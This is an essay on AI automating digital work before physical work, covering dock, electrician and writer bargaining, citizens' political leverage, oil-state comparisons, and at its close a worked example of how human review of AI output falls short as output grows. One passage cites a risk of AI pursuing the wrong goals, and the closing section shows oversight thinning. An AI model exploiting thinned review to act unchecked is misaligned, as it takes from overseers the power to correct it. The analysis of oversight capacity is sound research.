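The ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach handle more than 31% of US containerised cargo, according to *Strike vote by security workers threatens to halt most cargo* (Donegan, 2026). About 250 unarmed watchmen, roughly 2% of their union's workforce there, control the gates at terminals that move more than half of the two ports' cargo. In autumn 2026 they threatened to strike. *Watchmen Reach Tentative Deal at LA, Long Beach Ports* (MyNewsLA, 2026) reports that the employers' last known offer would have raised average full-time earnings from more than $170,000 to $198,000 and kept employer-paid health care worth more than $62,000 a year. The two sides reached a tentative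 deal on 21 November but didn't publish its terms.

If all 250 watchmen work full time, that rise would cost about $7 million a year. The ports moved more than 20 million containers in 2025, and the rise would add roughly 70 cents to the cost of each container that passes through the watchmen's terminals. A stoppage before Christmas would have cost the terminals far more.

The watchmen's skills aren't especially scarce. They check identity documents, patrol and report problems, and cameras could probably do some of that. But thousands of longshore workers, clerks and foremen might have refused to cross their picket line. The employers could perhaps have replaced 250 guards, but not all those other workers too. The watchmen had so much leverage partly because the other workers had also organised.

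### The East Coast dock strike

In October 2024, a strike by the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) closed container ports on the US East and Gulf Coasts for three days. Fortune (2025) reports 45,000 strikers, while FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* reports that the resulting agreement covers 24,000 container workers. The strikers returned to work after winning a 62% raise over six years, or about 8% a year, which takes the top hourly rate from $39 to $63. Nearly 99% of voting members approved the final contract in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

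Automation took three more months to settle. The contract, published by the port employers' alliance USMX (2026), runs until 30 September 2030 and includes these terms:

- Employers can't build fully automated terminals or use fully automated container-handling equipment, meaning equipment "devoid of human interaction".
- They can't use remotely operated cranes to load and unload ships.
- New yard cranes need at least one operator each whenever the terminal is serving ships and lorries at the same time.
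- Employers can't use automation or AI for clerical work.

The rule on yard cranes removes much of the reason to buy semi-automated ones. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes a terminal in New Jersey where cranes travel part of the way by themselves and workers use video to place the containers. One person there can handle several cranes.

The union can delay other new technology but can't veto it. An employer must negotiate locally for up to 120 days, then go to a joint committee, and then to binding arbitration. Without extensions, that takes about seven months plus the hearing. A terminal that breaks the rules owes $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which some terminals might be willing to pay. But if a terminal refuses to admit the violation, the union can also withhold its labour.

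The ban on clerical AI protects digital work through the leverage of physical workers. Software could take over much of what a dock clerk does at a computer, but the clerk belongs to the same union as the people who unload the ships. Clerks must even watch every lorry pass the gate live rather than on a recording.

In the contract's first test, the union sued the Virginia Port Authority, alleging that the port's operator had installed automated yard cranes at Norfolk without consulting the union. The authority replied that the operator, not the authority, was the employer. A federal court dismissed the case in February 2026, largely on technical grounds (Chirls, *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*). The cranes were already in place by then, though the union can file again.

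The employers' Pacific Maritime Association (2025) points out that the main West Coast dockworkers' contract accepts robotic terminals and forbids the union to interfere with labour-saving devices. One terminal in Long Beach already uses driverless trucks and cranes. Yet 250 watchmen at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach could still threaten most of Long Beach's cargo. Automating much of a workplace can strengthen the remaining workers' bargaining position, as long as the work still can't be done without them.

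### Electricians and data centres

Workers who build data centres have gained mainly because they are scarce. Fortune (2026) cites a trade association's estimate that US construction needs 349,000 more workers in 2026, and a union's estimate that electrical work makes up 45% to 70% of a data centre's construction cost. Both organisations benefit from drawing attention to the shortage, but pay near some big projects suggests it is real. The Texas Tribune interviewed an electrical contractor in Abilene who paid $20 an hour and lost five workers to data centres paying $35, plus overtime and living expenses. Oxford Economics cites reports that specialists can double their wages by moving to data-centre projects.

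Wage gains are much smaller nationally. Payscale's *Are AI data centers fueling wage growth in construction jobs?* found no large rise in construction wages overall, though base pay rose 5.6% in a year for one grade of experienced plumber and 3.6% for one grade of heating and cooling mechanic.

The Abilene electricians raised their pay by changing jobs, without having to strike or bargain over anything else. They may have more positional power than they have used, though it lasts only until the building is finished. According to Fortune (2025), Bank of America estimated that the largest cloud companies would spend $611 billion worldwide in 2025 and 2026, and expensive chips earn nothing until they have power.

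An earlier boom shows how a union can lose ground this way. *The DATA CENTER Surge*, by the main US electricians' union (IBEW), describes the construction of a nuclear plant in Louisiana decades ago. Hundreds of members left ordinary jobs for the plant's higher wages, and their old customers couldn't find enough electricians. Nearly 1,000 non-union electricians worked and trained on the site but never became full members. When the project ended, they could compete with the union for its usual work.

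### Drivers

Professional drivers have less leverage against companies that run driverless vehicles, because those companies don't depend on drivers. If Uber drivers in San Francisco stopped work, many passengers would take a Waymo. Aurora had an observer in its lorries because the manufacturer asked for one, not because drivers had bargained for it.

Drivers have turned to governments. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in heavy driverless lorries. The Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, supported the bills, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Most ride-hailing drivers lack a federal right to bargain collectively because companies class them as independent contractors. In 2024, Massachusetts voters gave ride-hailing drivers there a way to form unions. That could help them negotiate pay with Uber, but a contract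 with Uber wouldn't bind a rival that uses no drivers.

Parcel drivers are in a better position to bargain when one company employs them all and needs them every day. A strike would stop that company's deliveries until it had enough driverless vehicles and a way to carry each parcel from the kerb to the door.

### How the writers' agreement held up

The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 is the best-known case of digital workers bargaining over AI. After almost five months, the studios agreed not to treat AI-generated text as a writer's work and not to make writers use AI. Michigan Public (2023) reports that 99% of voting members approved the contract.

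The guild renewed the contract in April 2026, this time with 90% in favour, according to WGA (2026). The renewal kept all the 2023 protections. On the use of scripts to train AI, however, writers won only a right to written notice when a studio licenses their work to a commercial system. The guild can then ask to discuss payment, but the studios don't have to agree to pay.

The financial terms were less generous too. Most minimum rates will rise by about 11% over four years, compared with 13% over the three years of the 2023 contract. The companies will add $280 million to the health fund, but writers will pay higher premiums and some will find it harder to qualify. In its summary, the WGA says the fund has come under strain because the industry has shrunk and there are fewer jobs.

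Cuts in spending on streaming series explain at least some of the lost work, so the losses aren't clear evidence that AI weakened the writers. They do show the limits of the writers' kind of protection, since the studios kept their promises about how they would use AI but never promised to hire a certain number of writers. The dockworkers' rule of one operator per crane at least ties the number of jobs to the number of cranes.

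### What weakens the position of physical workers

Displaced office workers could lower physical workers' pay without taking their jobs. If tens of millions of people look for physical work, other jobs will pay less and be harder to find, so everyone's fallback will be worth less. In the formula, each dollar off the fallback lowers pay by 1 − *β* dollars, so workers with little bargaining power (a low *β*) would lose most of that dollar.

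The newcomers would also make strikes riskier. US employers can permanently replace workers who strike over pay, and replacements would be easier to find with AI directing their work, especially in jobs that need no licence.

Even workers in critical jobs don't always have bargaining power. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who were striking illegally, and kept flights going with supervisors, military staff and controllers who stayed at work. In the 2024 dock strike, the dockworkers' leverage depended partly on President Joe Biden's decision not to seek a court order that could have suspended the strike for 80 days.

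Most American workers have no union to call a strike. In 2024, only 9.9% belonged to one, and in the private sector only 5.9% did. Scarcity also does less to raise workers' pay when they have few employers to choose from, as nurses do in a town with one hospital. Elena Prager and Matt Schmitt studied US hospital mergers and found that, four years after the mergers that most reduced local competition, nurses' and pharmacy workers' pay was about 7% lower than it would otherwise have been.

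*Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Bivens and Zipperer, 2024) argues that employers' power matters much more than technology. It cites the late 1990s, when the internet spread quickly, yet low unemployment brought healthy wage growth for most workers. The example supports the paper's view that institutions matter, but even with the internet, employers still needed people for almost every kind of job. AI that does most digital work would be a much bigger change and might make low unemployment harder to achieve.

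### Threats from robots that haven't arrived

Employers can use the threat of automation in wage negotiations before they buy any robots. Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, built a model of the US labour market in which a firm can automate a vacant job instead of filling it. In the model, this option weakens workers' bargaining position and holds back wages even in a boom, when a shortage of workers would normally push pay up. Leduc and Liu fitted the model to US data, but it assumes that the threat of automation affects bargaining, so the result doesn't directly prove that it does.

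Stronger evidence comes from a different threat, that of closing the workplace. Kate Bronfenbrenner, a labour researcher at Cornell University, studied more than 400 US union elections in 1998 and 1999. Employers threatened to close all or part of the workplace in over half of them. Unions won 38% of elections with such threats and 51% of those without. Yet fewer than 3% of employers closed all or part of a workplace after the union won.

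Employers may have made more threats where they already expected to win, which would exaggerate the effect. Still, the study suggests that a threat can influence workers even when employers seldom carry it out, contrary to Binmore's stricter account. Workers often can't tell whether their plant is likely to close, and it would be just as hard for them to judge whether a robot could do their job next year. Threats of automation should be most effective in warehouses and factories, where workers have seen robots operating, and less effective with plumbers, who have less reason to believe them.

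US law also favours employers. Rogers (2020), in *The Law and Political Economy of Workplace Technological Change*, explains that companies can typically install technology without their workers' agreement, unless a contract prevents it. He also argues that employers sometimes choose machines to weaken workers rather than to raise output. If so, workers with a lot of bargaining power may face automation sooner than costs alone would justify.

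### Would strong bargaining bring robots sooner?

Scarce labour encourages automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries with faster-ageing populations use more industrial robots, and that ageing explains about a third of the differences in robot adoption between countries. The Bracero programme had brought hundreds of thousands of Mexicans a year to work on American farms. Its end in 1964 was supposed to raise American farm workers' pay, but Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found no such effect. Farmers used more machines where suitable ones existed, and grew less of some crops where they didn't.

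The farm case is a warning for physical workers because machines removed most of the advantage farmworkers gained from being scarce. But that outcome depended on machines that were ready or nearly ready, such as the tomato harvester. Nobody knows how to build a robot electrician, so employers couldn't use one to relieve a shortage of electricians, although the shortage would give investors a reason to fund the research.

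Strong union bargaining can also make firms less willing to buy equipment that helps workers and more willing to buy equipment that replaces them. Suppose a better lift costs a firm $6 an hour and raises the value of a mechanic's work by $10. If her union secures half the gain, her pay rises by $5 and the firm keeps $5, so it loses $1 an hour. A robot that replaces her at $40 an hour when she earns $50 saves the firm $10.

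An agreement made in advance can avoid this. If the union fixes its price for the lift at $2 an hour, both sides gain. Wright's *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* proposes a more general version of this idea, in which greater power for workers hurts employers up to some intermediate level but can benefit them beyond it. This is presumably because a strong union can make a deal and keep its members to it. Some evidence from Europe supports the idea, as Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini found that workplaces there with employee representatives tended to use more advanced technology. Most American unions are too small for deals like this, so in the United States the incentive to replace workers seems more likely to outweigh the gains from cooperation.

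### Who could secure lasting terms?

Workers have the best chance of winning good terms that last if their absence would stop work that can't be delayed or moved, if they act together, and if robots are still far from doing their jobs. Unionised workers who repair power lines meet all three conditions, and so do nurses in many unionised hospitals. Dockworkers are well organised and hard to bypass, but some ports have already automated part of their work.

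Technicians who keep data centres running have less bargaining power than it might seem, because a company can often move computing to another site during a dispute. Nobody can move or postpone the work of home care aides, and robots can do little of it. But the aides work alone in separate homes, and a strike would first hurt the people they look after.

A contractual veto over automation expires with the contract unless workers still have enough leverage to renew it. The dockworkers' contract expires in September 2030, around the time robots may become capable of much structured physical work. If they do, the union will negotiate its next protections from a weaker position. Cargo can also shift to ports with fewer restrictions.

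Job guarantees are easier for employers to accept, because employers can automate as people retire. In 1960 the West Coast dockworkers' union let employers mechanise in return for about $5 million a year, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. Under such deals, the losses tend to fall on people who haven't been hired yet. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that many factory workers exposed to robots stayed with the same employer, often in a different job, while fewer young people found work in manufacturing.

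A share of the income from automation could last longer than either. East Coast shippers have paid a "container royalty" since 1960, when the union sought compensation for the jobs that containers would eliminate. The first royalty is still $1 a ton on containers that union members don't pack or unpack, but US prices have risen roughly elevenfold since then, so each dollar buys less than a tenth of what it did. Growing trade has made up for much of that loss. Labor Notes estimates that the new contract's better royalty terms could bring workers at busy ports tens of thousands of dollars more a year.

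Royalties still depend on a union that can renew the contract. Shares are safer in that respect, because property law protects shareholders even when nobody needs their labour. But shares in a single employer are risky. In 1994 employees of United Airlines accepted pay cuts in return for 55% of the company, and its bankruptcy in 2002 wiped out their stake. A group with temporary leverage would do better to ask for payments into a fund that owns many companies, including some that make or use robots.

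Gains for a few trades would do little for most other people. The United States has about 800,000 electricians, roughly 0.5% of its workforce, and far fewer dockworkers. Higher pay for these workers raises the price of homes, data centres and imports, though by only 70 cents a container in the watchmen's case. Unions helped non-members more when they were larger. In 1973, about a third of men in the private sector belonged to one. Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld estimated that the decline of unions explains a fifth to a third of the growth in US wage inequality between 1973 and 2007, partly because non-union employers used to match union pay.

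Physical and digital workers could spread the gains more directly by bargaining together. The dock clerks keep digital jobs that software could do because they bargain together with crane operators. Hospital administrators could do the same with nurses, as could a power company's office staff with its line workers. Nurses and line workers would have to use some of their leverage for colleagues whose work the employer no longer needs, and they might be less willing to do so as the number of those colleagues grew.

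## Would citizens keep their political influence?

People whose work no employer needs can still vote. Whether their votes would continue to matter depends on why governments listen to citizens. One explanation is that governments need people's taxes, work and military service. If so, most people would have little influence once machines met all three needs. Automating only digital work wouldn't meet all of them. In the period before physical work was automated too, established democracies would probably keep responding to voters, but autocracies would have less reason to give people a say.

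### The argument from dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state little by little, without any AI system trying to seize power. A state that no longer relied on its citizens' labour would have little incentive to represent them. AI might also give the state far more influence over what people believe, which would make it harder for them to organise against the state.

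The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. In their view, powerful organisations look after people because people earn them money and can threaten their power by voting or revolting. Governments build schools partly because educated people pay more tax, but a government that lives on oil money gains much less from schools. Drago and Laine expect AI that replaces workers to have the same effect, but more strongly, because oil runs out and the oil industry still needs people to manage it.

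They also answer the common objection that parents will always want human teachers. Parents may want them, but a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has no economic reason to pay for human teachers. This reply assumes that parents' votes no longer matter much, which is the point in dispute.

Drago and Laine mention the period between digital and physical automation only in passing. They say that oil states still need some people to get the oil out of the ground, and that people might likewise earn money from manual work until robots improve.

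### How far do rights depend on leverage?

Anton Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, describes three views of what would happen to people's rights and incomes if AI did nearly all work.

On the "thin veneer" view, democracy and welfare depend on citizens' leverage. People won their rights because they could strike or revolt, and would lose them once they couldn't. Their role as consumers wouldn't protect them, because a government that taxed AI companies to fund welfare could choose not to levy the tax, and the companies' owners would spend the money instead.

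The "deep utopia" view is that people want to share and will do so once there is plenty. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, points out that societies have given more to welfare and charity as they grew richer over the centuries. Leicht concedes that this trend continued even as armies became smaller and more technological, which is hard to explain on the thin veneer view. But he doubts that a decent life will become trivially cheap. A coal miner's standard of living in 1900 would cost little today, but nobody can buy it because the goods on sale have changed.

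Leicht prefers a "thick veneer" view, in which institutions would keep working for some time out of habit and then decay. People support welfare partly because they face similar risks and can imagine losing their own jobs. A small class of owners who never worked alongside everyone else might start to see welfare as a waste. He cites the recent American cuts to foreign aid as evidence that governments will end even cheap and useful spending when its recipients have no leverage. However, displaced American office workers can vote in American elections, unlike the people abroad who receive American aid.

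Leicht is writing about full automation, which he considers distant. Under the thin veneer view, office workers would lose influence during the interval, while soldiers and electricians would gain it. Under the thick veneer view, little would change within five to fifteen years, because most voters would still remember what it was like to need a job.

### How much tax rests on digital work?

Governments would lose revenue well before they could do without workers. In the 2024 fiscal year, the US federal government raised about $4.9 trillion, with about 49% coming from individual income tax, 35% from payroll taxes and 11% from corporate income tax. Wages make up roughly two-thirds of reported income. If they account for the same share of individual income tax, taxes on pay supply about 68% of federal revenue (⅔ × 49% + 35%).

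Jobs that people could do from home account for 46% of US wages, so taxes on those wages provide about 31% of federal revenue. The true share may be slightly higher, because these jobs pay more and income tax rates rise with income. But many of these jobs, such as teaching, might not disappear.

Some displaced workers would find other jobs and pay tax on their new wages. The table assumes that they would take a 31% pay cut, the average difference in pay between jobs that people can and can't do from home. The last column shows the share of federal revenue that would come from companies if the government raised company taxes enough to make up for the lost revenue.

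| Pay lost from remote-doable jobs | Displaced workers who find other work | Federal revenue lost | Company taxes' share after filling the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Half | 10% | 21% |
| All | Half | 20% | 31% |
| All | None | 31% | 42% |

Drago and Laine report that oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They suggest that the intelligence curse is taking hold when a country's sources of revenue start to resemble theirs. By this test, automating all work that can be done remotely would make the United States about as dependent on companies for revenue as Norway is on oil.

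In 1952, corporate income tax raised about 32% of US federal revenue, and Congress still listened to voters. The companies that paid it employed millions of people, so the government had a strong interest in a healthy and educated workforce. In the interval between the automation of digital work and physical work, the government would have a similar interest in the people who do physical work, but it might spend more on apprenticeships and less on universities if graduates' jobs had disappeared.

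Lost tax revenue might also be hard to replace. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI systems aren't taxable persons, and that displaced workers need more unemployment benefit and retraining just as tax revenue from pay falls. Federal taxes take a little over a quarter of the average dollar of US pay. If an employer replaced a worker and kept the whole saving as profit, corporate tax would take at most 21% of it. If competition forced the employer to cut its prices instead, there would be less profit to tax. Countries without large AI companies could do worse, because much of the profit might go abroad.

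### What governments would still need from people

Governments that had automated their paperwork would still need human soldiers and police to use force. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty and roughly 700,000 police officers. Together they equal a little over 1% of its workforce, but their refusal to follow orders can be decisive. In August 1991, hardliners who tried to take over the Soviet government failed partly because special forces wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building.

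Surveillance is mostly digital work, so automation would let governments do it with far fewer people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Software could now read the letters and listen to the calls. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, cites a finding that at least 75 of 176 countries were already using AI for surveillance in 2019. Before physical work is automated, a government could therefore identify the organisers of a protest with few staff, but would still need police officers willing to arrest them. Arresting 50 organisers takes far fewer willing officers than dispersing a crowd of 50,000, so automated surveillance also reduces the government's dependence on the police.

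The same essay argues that even autonomous weapons would need supply chains, maintenance and organisation. Some people would therefore remain indispensable, but they would be a much smaller and more carefully chosen group than a conscript army.

Governments would also still need builders, nurses and care workers. A government that let hospitals decay would soon have fewer healthy people to build its power stations. But needing builders gives a government no reason to listen to former accountants, who would depend on their votes and on relatives and allies whose work was still in demand.

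### Data centres on the ballot

AI companies need land, electricity and water in particular places, and American law often lets local people refuse. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. All but one went against the industry, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five towns there, including Piqua and Urbana, banned data centres outright, and four others banned those using more than 25 megawatts.

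Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the ballot measures on data centres, and that 77% of voters sided against the data centres. An organiser in Florida said people kept bringing up their utility bills. Others worried about water, noise and pollution. The results show that many voters would turn down an industry that much of the stock market depends on, but they don't show that people would use this power to protect their work, since few seem to have been voting about jobs.

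Candidates for higher office also took up the issue during the campaign. KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, an Associated Press story, reports that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported tighter rules and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley opposed a moratorium at first but came out in favour of one after his Republican opponent put pressure on him. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds.

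Local votes have limits, though. Some measures were only advisory, and Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium. Only 23 states let citizens put measures on the ballot, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. CBPP, a budget research group, found that at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to cut tax subsidies for data centres, but only eight passed them. Data centres also weren't a top issue for most voters.

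State governments could overrule the towns, as some have done to get housing built. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) considers that unlikely because data centres are so unpopular. But a company that can't build in Piqua can try another county or country, and a ban on new data centres wouldn't close the more than 200 already operating in Ohio. Voters' leverage is therefore mostly over the industry's growth. It would be greatest while companies are short of computing capacity and racing to build more.

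### Oil and democracy

Oil states are the main evidence that governments neglect people they don't need. Michael Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviews hundreds of studies and concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. One analysis combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a clear negative effect on democracy. Ross also notes that Mexico had the highest oil and gas income of any country that has successfully moved to democracy since 1960.

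The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that oil countries may differ from others in lasting ways, such as their history, which could explain both their politics and their reliance on oil. So they followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they thought only eight might have suffered politically.

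In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it, and at five times the rate if only larger producers are counted as oil countries. Haber and Menaldo had combined about 175 years in which oil made little difference with about 30 in which it made a lot. They had also compared oil countries with their own past, which hid that other countries were becoming democratic faster.

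Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or negotiated better contracts, which gave them money they could use to cut taxes and reward supporters.

This complicates the comparison with AI. Private companies now collect most of the income from AI, so the industry is closer to the oil industry before the 1970s, when the oil curse was absent. A government that nationalised its AI companies, or taxed them very heavily, would be more like the later oil states. But the early oil companies were foreign, and AI companies in the United States and China could have more influence over their own governments.

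The oil research also mostly concerns autocracies that fail to become democratic, rather than democracies that collapse. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that countries with fairly strong democracies avoided political harm after discovering oil. Norway is the best-known case. The evidence therefore supports a warning about autocracies much better than a prediction that AI revenue would undermine established democracies.

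Not all autocrats with oil neglect their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of about $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one ruler since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea were still at 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine quote, think rulers such as Oman's spent on welfare because they feared revolt. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, states that most people in Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty, but the health figures make that very hard to believe of Oman.

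Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and drones would make revolt less of a threat, so a future ruler could behave like Equatorial Guinea's. Surveillance could have that effect in the interval between digital and physical automation, but drones that can control a city without soldiers or police would probably come later.

### Why did governments extend the vote?

If governments gave people the vote because they needed them, they might take it away once that need ends. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that democracy spread through competitive pressure between countries, not moral enlightenment. Consistent with this account, the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was conscripting teenagers to fight in Vietnam.

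Economists and political scientists have other explanations for why countries extended the vote. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites did so to avoid revolution, because the poor wouldn't have believed a mere promise of help. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that many of Britain's existing voters supported reform because politicians with a larger electorate would have to offer public goods, such as sewers, instead of favours. Adam Przeworski studied extensions around the world and found that poorer men tended to gain the vote after unrest, while women more often gained it because parties expected to win their support.

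These explanations predict different outcomes for the interval. If fear of revolt keeps governments responsive, cheap surveillance could weaken democracy within a few years. If competition between parties does, displaced office workers would keep their influence as long as elections were fair, because a party that ignored tens of millions of voters would lose to one that didn't.

People have also lost the vote while their labour was still needed. Planters in Louisiana relied heavily on Black workers, yet the number of registered Black voters there fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, after the state introduced literacy and property requirements for voting. The workers couldn't easily withhold their labour, because they had few other job options and faced violence if they organised. This suggests that governments can depend on people without listening to them, so physical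 workers couldn't count on keeping their influence just because robots couldn't yet do their jobs.

### Pensioners

Pensioners have a lot of political influence although few of them work. About one in five Americans aged 65 or over has a job, but about 75% of this age group voted in 2024, compared with 48% of those aged 18 to 24. Social Security, the public pension, takes up more than a fifth of federal spending. In 2005 President George W. Bush proposed moving part of Social Security into private accounts, but Congress never voted on the plan.

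The political scientist Andrea Campbell found that Social Security helped make older Americans active in politics. It gave them a benefit to defend, and enough money and free time to defend it. A generous payment to displaced workers might have the same effect.

Other people outside work have done much worse than pensioners. In 1996 Congress ended the guarantee of cash aid for poor families with children, and the number of recipients fell by more than half within five years. Recipients were fewer than pensioners and voted less, and many other voters thought they hadn't earned the money. Pensioners have paid into the system, and almost everyone expects to become one.

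Displaced office workers would start out more like pensioners. They would be numerous, educated and used to voting, and would have paid tax for years. Their children might be in a weaker position if the children had never held a job. That decline fits Leicht's idea of slow decay, but it would take a generation, longer than the interval is likely to last in the United States.

### Replies to the disempowerment argument

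Tom Davidson of Forethought, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that states may neglect people whose labour they don't need, but he thinks this would concentrate power among some people rather than take it from everyone. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they did earn wages, governments could tax them. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China, or the heads of AI companies, would lose control if their AI systems told them the truth and did what they wanted. He guesses that everyone losing power in this way is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing the wrong goals.

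His reply would reassure heads of state more than most citizens. People who own no shares don't benefit from shareholders being human. Governments also enforce property rights and taxes, so people who live on dividends or benefits depend on the government's goodwill more than people who can go back to work do.

Davidson also argues that the problem would develop slowly enough for people to respond as it appeared. This is more plausible for the interval than for full automation, because five to fifteen years would include at least one presidential election and several congressional elections. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), another critique, notes that gradual scenarios tend to assume uninterrupted technical progress. Voters might interrupt that progress, for example through the data-centre votes.

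*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, argues that people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could share the gains through tax credits or a universal basic income. People would keep the legal right to vote, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would still respond to voters. The experience of pensioners answers that doubt better than the legal right does.

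### What could people secure while they still have influence?

Shared ownership of capital would give people an income that doesn't depend on work. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen. At a 3% annual return, it could pay each of them about $9,000 a year. A fund with as much money per person in the United States would need more than $100 trillion.

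Suppose the US government instead invested 2% of national output, about $600 billion a year, and earned 5% on it. After ten years the fund would hold roughly $22,000 a person, enough to pay each person about $670 a year. So a fund started at the beginning of the interval would still be too small to replace wages by the end, unless the government put in much more or AI companies' shares rose enormously. The country has made a very small start with a 2025 law that puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born between 2025 and 2028.

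*Position* proposes taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and urges governments to act before they lose the incentive. But a government that relied mainly on this tax would depend on AI companies in much the way oil states depend on oil. Todd Moss of the Center for Global Development suggested that oil states pay their oil revenue directly to citizens and then tax part of it back, so that the government still has to ask citizens for money. This could also work for revenue from a token tax.

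Alaska's experience suggests how secure such payments might be. The state has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Its constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016, when oil revenue fell, the governor cut the payment by half to $1,022, and the state's supreme court later ruled that legislators could decide the amount each year. This happened even though the great majority of adult recipients could vote and most of those of working age had jobs.

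Individual accounts might be safer, because taking someone's property usually causes more anger than reducing a payment, but a government can still take them. Argentina's government took over the country's private pension accounts in 2008, promising state pensions in return. Constitutional rights can fail too. Although the Fifteenth Amendment banned racial discrimination in voting, Louisiana kept nearly all its Black citizens from the polls for decades, and the amendment had little effect there until the federal government enforced it in the 1960s.

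Arrangements like these would probably survive the interval in a working democracy, but they would be less secure afterwards, when a government might no longer need people even to enforce its orders. Broad ownership would help, because wealthy and well-connected people would lose money too if a government seized the shares.

Another approach is to deliberately preserve some of the government's dependence on people. Leicht suggests keeping human roles where automation is slow anyway, and Drago and Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse*, want developers to build technologies that keep people relevant. A law could require that only humans make arrests or carry out military operations at home. During the interval, this would cost almost nothing, since robots couldn't do most of that work. Later, competition with other countries would push governments to loosen limits on armies abroad, but would put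 much less pressure on rules for the police. A government could still repeal the law, but it would need its existing officers to stand by while it built and deployed the robots.

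## Can people still oversee AI when it does most digital work?

Oversight of AI takes knowledge, time and authority. If an AI system prepares a hospital's drug orders, the pharmacist overseeing it needs to recognise a dangerous dose, have a few minutes to check each order, and have the power to block it. If she lacks one of these, the other two achieve little. If AI automated digital work before physical work, reviewers would run short of time first, because AI can produce work much faster than people can read it. Their knowledge would probably fade more slowly, as they stopped practising and employers trained fewer beginners.

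### Who would do the checking?

Checking AI's output is digital work and takes much the same skill as producing that output. A lawyer can find flaws in a contract because she has drafted hundreds of them. Once software drafts the contracts, her firm no longer needs her main skill, so the people best able to check AI are among the first whose jobs it automates.

The physical jobs that survive don't keep people employed to review AI's digital work. An electrician will still have work, but she can't tell whether an AI-written payroll program is leaking data. Some physical workers can check AI in their own field, as when a nurse notices that a dose looks wrong for her patient, but such checks would cover only a small part of what AI does.

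Tens of millions of displaced American office workers would be available to check AI's work, but somebody would have to pay them. At $40 an hour, a 15-minute check costs $10, which could be many times the cost of the AI's work. A firm will pay that when a mistake would cost it more, as with a merger contract. It has less reason to pay when the mistake harms someone else, such as a job applicant whom software wrongly rejects.

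### The arithmetic of review

The share of output that people can check is

share checked = (reviewers × minutes each has per day) ÷ (outputs per day × minutes per check)

Suppose an insurance firm's staff write 500 reports a day. Twenty reviewers each have six hours a day for checking, and a proper check takes 15 minutes, so each can check 24 reports. Together they can check 480, or 96% of the total. AI then takes over the writing, and output grows eightfold, to 4,000 reports a day. The table assumes that 1% of reports contain a serious fault, that a 15-minute check finds 70% of faults, and that a two-minute check finds 20%. All these numbers are invented.

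| Situation | Reports a day | Minutes per check | Reviewers | Share checked | Faults missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write the reports | 500 | 15 | 20 | 96% | 1.6 |
| AI writes eight times as many | 4,000 | 15 | 20 | 12% | 37 |
| The firm also halves its reviewers | 4,000 | 15 | 10 | 6% | 38 |
| The 20 reviewers rush | 4,000 | 2 | 20 | 90% | 33 |
| The firm hires enough reviewers | 4,000 | 15 | 167 | 100% | 12 |

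An eightfold rise in output is plausible. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human code review became a bottleneck.

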